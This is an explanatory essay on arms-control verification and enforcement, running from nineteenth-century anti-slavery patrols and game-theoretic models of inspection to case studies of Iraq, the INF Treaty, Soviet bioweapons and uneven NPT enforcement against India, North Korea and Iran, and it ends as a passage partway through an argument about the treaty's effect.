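Britain had the world's strongest navy but used force selectively. It overrode Portugal in 1839 and Brazil in 1850, but gave way to the United States in 1841 and 1858. In 1845 it also agreed to suspend its search treaty with France, after years of French anger over the boarding of merchant ships. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises the myths about the campaign and concludes that governments should use force sparingly.

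Enforcement also depended on who was in office, since the Dissenters could keep the campaign going through changes of government but could not keep its tactics consistent. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, persuaded a local chief to ban the trade, and burned the Spanish traders' storehouses. Slaving in the area dropped steeply, and Palmerston told other captains to follow Denman's example. Palmerston's successor as foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, then circulated legal advice that such raids were unlawful, and the traders came back.

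Governments could do much to keep slaves from being imported into their own territory. By the 1830s, the United States and France had largely stopped slave imports into American territory and the French Caribbean, although the United States had refused British searches of its ships and France had accepted them only in 1831. Patrols alone never achieved this anywhere. Britain's main contribution was to make the trade riskier for decades and to force Brazil's reluctant government to act.

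## Detecting violations and why states resist inspection

Verification means checking whether parties comply, by inspection, required reports or remote observation. It can reveal too little to prove that a state is complying, or so much that the state is no longer safe. A British officer who searched a suspected slave ship learned almost nothing about the defences of the country whose flag it flew, but inspectors in a missile factory may learn a great deal, and the government that admits them has to assume that its rival will use what they find.

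Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this trade-off between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016 and could save a lot of money by agreeing to avoid arms races. The usual explanation for why they rarely agree is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse unrestricted inspections, which could remove that fear.

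### How much detection a deal needs

The model has two states, A and B. B could build new weapons, and A wants to prevent it. Under a deal, B does not arm, and in return A offers it a better share of whatever they are disputing. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends, which may lead to an arms race or a war.

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A has only its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal can then hold if

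δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The symbols mean:

- δ: how much a state values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 100 next period is worth 90 now.
- λ: the chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ: the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S: the surplus, or what the two states gain in total from having a deal instead of arming or fighting.
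- k: what one attempt to arm costs B.
- W: what B can expect in future once it has the new weapons.
- V: what B can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k now for a λ chance of improving its prospects from V to W. The left side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, because A would prefer no deal to giving up more. B loses that reward if its cheating succeeds, since it will then reveal its weapons to bargain with them, or if the cheating fails and A detects it.

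In an invented example, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 0.5 and W − V is 2. The right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.13. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5, or 0.045 + 0.405τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.085 ÷ 0.405, or about 0.21 per period.

At that rate of detection, a state that kept cheating would have about a one-in-three chance of getting its weapons before A caught it. But it would lose the reward whether or not A caught it first, so a modest chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating.

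If S falls by half, to 0.25, τ must be at least 0.53. If S stays at 0.5 but B can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), τ must be at least about 0.61. This example varies one number at a time, although in the full model the surplus depends on the costs of arming and fighting. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring than a beginner. A total ban on nuclear weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any.

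### What changes when a state admits inspectors

Inspectors make A more likely to detect a violation, which raises τ in the same condition. S and V may also change, because A might now use what the inspectors learned to attack B as punishment for cheating.

If inspectors could learn whether B was arming and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would notice a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither state would be militarily worse off for having tried, and both would save money while the deal lasted.

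Real inspectors also see other things, such as how B guards a base or how few shells it has in store. A deal with inspectors therefore has to meet a second condition. Let X be what A can expect from a war or arms race if it exploits this information, and Y what B can expect if it throws the inspectors out and then tries to arm. The condition is

1 + δX + Y ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in future, with one period's worth set to 1. The 1 on the left is the current period's share, which the two states have already divided. When δ is 0.9, the total is 10. If Y is 4, X can be at most about 5.6. If X were higher, no division of the 10 would give both states enough to stay in the deal.

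The two conditions set a minimum and a maximum detection rate. If A needs a rate of at least 0.21 and inspections become too revealing for B at 0.4, any rate between those two satisfies both sides. If A needs at least 0.53, no rate can satisfy both.

### Iraq after 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, United Nations inspectors went in to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from them for years, and they found out about it only after President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. After that, American officials had little reason to feel reassured when inspectors found no evidence of weapons.

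Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his opponents at home, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

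Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence of what Saddam feared, but this claim is harder to support because it assumes that American leaders wanted to remove him mainly over his weapons and would have left him in power if inspectors had cleared him. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

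### Warships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

Starting with the Washington Naval Treaty, the great powers agreed in the 1920s and 1930s to limit their large warships, but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper reports could reveal a violation in time for rivals to respond. The British Admiralty accepted that a ship might secretly exceed its permitted weight slightly, but expected to discover any large excess without inspections.

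Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor from outside. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who wanted strict controls, admitted that it had worked.

Britain refused similar inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The government wanted to hide this weakness from France as well as from possible enemies. Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and French inspectors might have discovered that it was unable to.

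A rival explanation is that the powers limited weapons suited to attack and left defensive ones alone. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the negotiating records they examined. The powers never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and the historian E. H. Carr observed that each state described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### Inspections during the Cold War

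In 1951 the CIA warned that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The Soviet government had the same worry, and during talks on a nuclear test ban it rejected compulsory inspections as espionage. But in 1959 it accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its other military forces. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. A state's public position is therefore weak evidence of what it would agree to.

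Better satellites made some deals possible without inspectors. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to satellites that could monitor fixed missile silos. States also used treaties to protect this kind of monitoring. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) counts ten treaty clauses against interfering with it, all in bilateral agreements.

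Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because crews could move the banned missiles at night on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. In later talks, it asked for access to a single production site, where a sensor would detect a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

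According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic opponents of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents were so powerful because neither side would accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's sceptics. Both explanations could be true, since some opponents would have rejected a treaty however strict its inspections were.

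### Distinguishability and integration

Political scientists have since linked the trade-off to two properties of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily observers can tell its military form from its civilian form. When the two look alike, a state needs more monitoring to be sure that others are complying. The second is integration, or how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is in use everywhere, inspectors learn about much more than the banned weapon, so states will accept less monitoring.

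The researchers classified 24 weapons technologies by these properties. Some changed over time and appear more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements face few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. |
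| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can often tolerate. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and spacecraft after 1970. Almost no agreements exist. |

Civilian nuclear plants can produce material for bombs, so outsiders need to inspect them. But inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspections under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would help the Soviet Union steal industrial secrets. They also expected the inspections to show that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack it.

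Weapons for attacking satellites were a much harder case. The superpowers failed to agree on limits in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. Inspections might have shown what each spacecraft was for, but by then both militaries relied on satellites for tasks such as navigation and choosing targets. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

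This approach also gives another explanation for why SALT I succeeded. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and civilian spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Satellites improved at about the same time as the missiles became more distinctive, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

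Sorting technologies into high and low categories also takes judgement, and the researchers already knew which negotiations had succeeded. But their scheme does explain why states accepted inspections of nuclear plants and refused them for spacecraft, which the label "dual-use" cannot explain.

### Political upheaval as an opportunity

The properties of a weapon usually change slowly, so they can't fully explain why rivals reach a deal in one year and not in another. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman points to political volatility, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the wars between states.

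Volatility makes outsiders less sure of what a government will do. Friendly states that had relied on an informal understanding may then hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may risk a deal, but only with strict monitoring.

Inspections can make a deal worth trying even when a state thinks its rival will probably cheat. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the state if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections but only 5 with them, because it finds out sooner. When the state is 90 per cent sure that the rival will cheat, it loses 3.5 on average even with inspections. If a change of leader reduces that to 60 per cent, the state gains 1 on average with inspections but still loses 8 without them.

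The INF Treaty fits this pattern. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying how the Iran–Contra scandal and losses in the midterm elections had weakened Reagan. But Gorbachev's government both created uncertainty and took a more relaxed view of inspections, so this case alone cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a change in what leaders wanted.

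### The Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for no inspections. Biology is hard to police because the organisms are microscopic and laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicines and weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet scientists both bred hardier, more virulent or antibiotic-resistant strains before the ban.

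The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, an organisation within its civilian microbiology industry, and gave it several existing factories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons across all Soviet institutions. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat, 15,000 at military institutes and 10,000 in work on weapons against crops and livestock.

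Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. But in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from Biopreparat, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had thought, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. The Soviet Union had by then been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for about fifteen years.

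The lack of inspections also left the United States unable to prove its own compliance. It had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials believed the programme was continuing in secret. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think this belief helped drive the Soviet programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Inspections might have reassured Soviet leaders, but it is unclear whether that would have stopped their programme.

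Negotiators later drafted a verification protocol for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Doubts about Russia's compliance remain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what had happened at three of its military laboratories since 1992, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the State Department still raises concerns in its annual reports.

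### How air samples exposed a banned gas

Detection was much easier for CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all production to end by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who track the gas in air samples from around the world, reported that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012.

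Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to locate the source. They recorded spikes in the gas when the wind blew from certain directions, and researchers used models of air movement to trace it back. In 2019 the researchers reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and shut down illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise.

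Nobody needed China's permission to sample air in Korea, and the samples revealed no military secrets, so the trade-off did not arise. The violators also seem to have been private companies, which the Chinese government could punish without giving up anything it valued. In the Soviet case the government was the violator, and better detection might only have led to denials. Air measurements still missed things. The rise in emissions went unreported for about six years, and much of the world is too far from a suitable station for researchers to trace emissions to a region.

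### How many arms agreements include checks

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has compiled a database of arms control agreements since 1817. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, used it to classify 128 agreements, the latest from 2021, by their strongest form of oversight. In the top category, an independent body can check compliance. In the lower categories, states report on themselves or only consult each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

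These figures come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and other teams' work on the same database suggests some caution. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, confirm the total of 128 agreements. But "independent" describes the verification only loosely. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found 99 verification mechanisms in the database. In 58 of the 61 that belong to agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other. The paper's percentages for agreements among several states imply about 20 more of the same kind, so only about a fifth of the mechanisms involve inspectors from an international body. The teams differ on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements or 33.

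The figure of zero for the 2000s also depends on what counts as new verification. A 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required its members to accept international nuclear inspections. The count may omit this treaty because it relied on an existing inspectorate. A few corrections like this would not erase the drop from the 1990s.

An agreement without written oversight may still have effective monitoring. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, yet its members could follow each other's shipbuilding well enough. The share of agreements without written oversight therefore does not measure how many could be broken unnoticed.

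*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using features such as how much access inspectors have and whether a state can refuse them. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, but the Biological Weapons Convention would rank low on almost any scale.

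Strict verification does not seem to discourage states from ratifying agreements they have signed. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. But this is only weak evidence that inspections don't deter agreement. Governments that find inspections too dangerous usually say so during negotiations, and the researchers' database contains only finished agreements.

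Wan, Tefera and colleagues think verified agreements require the two sides to trust each other while both feel vulnerable, and that this combination disappeared after the 1990s. Vaynman argues instead that rivals can agree without trust if they become less certain that the other will cheat. The INF Treaty supports her view, since the two governments were still so wary of each other that they stationed inspectors outside each other's factories for thirteen years.

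## Uneven punishment under the nuclear non-proliferation rules

After inspectors find a violation, governments must then decide whether to punish it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they have punished some countries that sought the bomb much more than others. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a bomb and later got special permission to buy foreign reactors. Iran, which has no known bomb, has faced sanctions and two rounds of air strikes. Yet nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than leaders feared in the 1960s. This is one reason the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) draw lessons about AI from nuclear history.

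### The bargain and the inspectors

The five members that may keep nuclear weapons are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. The other members agreed not to have nuclear weapons, and in return the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a research institute in Washington, explains that nobody could force the five nuclear powers to disarm or the other countries to give up the right to build bombs, so the rules had to satisfy both groups. Many countries without nuclear weapons also relied on a superpower to protect them. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after the United States had repeated its promise to defend Japan.

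Each treaty member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. At first, inspectors mostly visited sites that the government had declared. Iraq exploited this by building a secret programme while it was a member. In response, the agency introduced a stricter agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. By October 2021, 137 states had concluded an Additional Protocol, but Iran, Egypt and Brazil had not brought one into force.

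### Why a violation may go unpunished

Inspectors can report what they find but cannot impose a penalty. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. If the Board finds a breach, it must report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. Any of its five permanent members can veto a penalty, and these are the same five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. If the Council imposes sanctions, each government has to enforce them on its own companies.

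Politics can affect every step. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to nearly weapons grade. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. A year later it made one against Iran. Iran had done much more secret work and cooperated less, but South Korea was also an American ally.

The Board can also delay. It found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025, but fifteen months later it had still not completed the required next step. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes the delay as patience, meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate. In September 2026, the four governments proposed a resolution to complete the step.

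The earlier formula for the gain from evasion, G > p × F, assumed that anyone who was caught would pay the penalty. If r is the chance that governments punish a violation they know about, cheating pays when

G > p × r × F.

Suppose a government values a bomb at 100 and would lose 400 if punished for building one. Inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If punishment always followed detection, the expected loss would be 320, more than the bomb is worth. If other governments punish only one detected violation in five, the expected loss is 64. Even perfect inspections would raise it only to 80, so better detection alone could not deter this government.

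Punishment is not always the best way to get a country to comply. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that governments caught with a weapons programme are more likely to stop if they can deny that they ever had one. Dual-use technology makes such denials plausible. A formal verdict of guilt may therefore make it harder for a government to back down, which gives the Board a good reason to avoid one. Leaving the question of guilt open also helps governments that want to protect a friendly country.

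### Seven countries compared

| Country | Inside or outside the treaty | What others found | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Outside | A secret weapons programme, by the late 1960s | In 1969 the United States agreed to tolerate it if Israel did not test or announce a bomb | Undeclared arsenal |
| India | Outside | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Stricter export rules, American sanctions in 1998, an exemption in 2008 | Nuclear-armed, with access to foreign reactors and fuel |
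| Pakistan | Outside | A secret enrichment programme in the 1970s | The United States cut aid in 1979, restored it in the 1980s and cut it again in 1990 | Nuclear-armed, tested in 1998 |
| Iraq | Inside | A secret programme, fully uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War | Sanctions, compulsory inspections, invasion in 2003 | Programme ended, government overthrown |
| Libya | Inside | Secret enrichment equipment, in 2003 | Secret talks with the United States and Britain after years of sanctions, mostly over terrorism | Programme given up, sanctions lifted |
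| North Korea | Inside until 2003 | Signs of undeclared plutonium, in 1992 | An aid deal in 1994, UN sanctions from 2006 | Nuclear-armed |
| Iran | Inside | Undeclared enrichment plant in 2002, findings of non-compliance in 2005 and 2025 | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb, but inspectors cannot account for its enriched uranium |

The difference is partly legal, since Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and so did not break it. But this explanation is awkward for the treaty's supporters, because all three kept their weapons, while only one of the four countries that joined and broke the rules has any.

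Strategic value better explains the uneven punishment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration then asked only that Pakistan not test a bomb, much as Nixon had done with Israel. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

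Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller see these deals as a fallback. In their view, the United States first tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building bombs, and when that failed, it tried to keep the bombs hidden so that neighbours would feel less pressure to build their own. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's collection, accepts much of this but suspects that the United States would have pushed harder if the three countries had been less useful to it.

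A country's ability to retaliate also seems to matter. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which no longer had an active nuclear programme, but did not attack North Korea, which had just left the treaty and had enough plutonium for at least one or two bombs. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and China had promised to defend North Korea.

The table makes enforcement look weaker than it was, because it leaves out countries that gave in early. In 1975 the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts with South Korea unless it joined the treaty, and South Korea joined. In 1976 inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium records, and the American ambassador threatened to end nuclear, military and economic help. Taiwan backed down, although it later resumed some of the work and had to stop again in 1988. Both were friends of the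 United States, but they depended on it so heavily that they gave in to threats alone.

### India's test and its exemption

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water (a liquid used to run some reactors) from the United States. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes.

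Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, but the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. According to research by Balazs Szalontai, which Nuti discusses in Maddux's collection, Soviet leaders had worried in the late 1960s that India's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would encourage West Germany to refuse it too. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, while a West German one could start a third world war. By 1974 West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China.

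The United States responded mainly by trying to stop the next country from doing the same. Its secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, brought together the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, to agree on common rules. This led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The new rules made it hard for countries outside the treaty to import nuclear technology, which gave them a reason to join. Indonesia had shown little interest in the treaty until it wanted power reactors. In 1978 its technology minister urged parliament to ratify the treaty so that the country could get foreign help.

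India tested more bombs in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2005 President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner, offered it civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and to continue its pause in testing. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was created in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from the rule against selling reactors to countries that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

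The exemption gave India much of what the treaty offers to countries that give up nuclear weapons, while letting India keep its own. Importing uranium for its civilian reactors also left more of its domestic supply available for bombs. Supporters could point out that India had never sold bomb technology and would now admit inspectors to more sites than before. Pakistan asked for the same terms, and the United States refused. China then sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed the sale.

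### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that its plutonium samples did not match its declarations, which suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out.

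The United States considered bombing the main reactor site but negotiated instead. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the treaty immediately, on the grounds that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993.

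The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month, but the Council imposed no penalty until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. It then banned sales of weapons, missile technology and luxury goods to the country. Each government had to apply the ban itself, and many did little. Later resolutions were much stricter, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017 and kept trading with China and Russia. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions.

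North Korea had used its membership to learn about nuclear technology, then left when inspections became a problem. The United States proposed making withdrawal harder at the treaty's 2010 review conference, but China and Russia, which had closer ties with North Korea, did not take up the idea. Stricter rules might have triggered a faster response, but they could not have removed the main obstacle to punishing North Korea. By 2003 an attack risked a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea, and China would not support sanctions severe enough to bring down a government on its border.

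### Iran from the 2015 deal to two wars

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant without telling inspectors. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran four years later. In 2015 Iran agreed with the Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

The agreement also included a way around the veto, which normally lets a single permanent member of the Council block sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions by itself.

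President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then stopped observing the limits and blocked inspectors from some sites, while other visits continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, not far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. PBS reports that Iran's stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, though Iran says its programme is peaceful.

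On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in by bombing nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. In September Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 procedure to bring back six UN resolutions, although Russia and China called the step invalid. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors were again visiting many of the undamaged facilities. They still had no access to the bombed sites and no information about the enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

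The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities were hit. In mid-June Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. The memorandum required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two sides gave themselves sixty days to settle their hardest disputes. But the ceasefire broke down after two weeks, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

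The dispute over inspections outlasted the sixty days. At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that inspectors had not seen the key sites since June 2025. On 19 November Iran rejected unlimited inspections while it remained under military threat. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

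The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants and may have delayed a bomb, but they also left inspectors unable to check where the uranium was. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure the stockpile. Without inspections, outsiders have to rely on spies and satellites to judge how much the attacks achieved.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review how it is working. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. This was the first time three in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

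*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a deadlock over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. A paragraph about North Korea's weapons had also disappeared, apparently because Russia opposed it.

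The five recognised nuclear states argued about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the lack of progress on this resistance as well as the Iran war.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous". The failure's immediate effect was small, because the treaty remains in force without such a document and the conference has no power to punish anyone. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that members still strongly supported the treaty in their speeches but did too little to carry it out. The next conference is in 2031.

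### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. As of late 2026, nine do: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

More than thirty countries have explored building a bomb. Only ten built their own, including South Africa, which made six bombs and had dismantled them by the time it joined the treaty in 1991. More than twenty stopped before building one. Sweden, for example, did years of research before giving up its plans in the 1960s. Not all of these countries abandoned a serious programme, since some did little more than study the idea.

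Kennedy's warning is also a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was describing a danger, partly to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, and he named no countries. Some of those he had in mind might have decided against building a bomb anyway, because it was expensive or an ally already protected them.

### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look effective even if it did nothing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb. Five of those 20 join the treaty because of pressure from allies, as do 75 of the 80 that don't want one, for their own reasons. Over the next decade, 40 per cent of the countries that want a bomb start a programme, whether or not they are members, and none of the others do. That makes 2 programmes among the 80 members (2.5 per cent) and 6 among the 20 non-members (30 per cent). Members are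 one-twelfth as likely to start a programme, but only because a much smaller share of them wanted a bomb.

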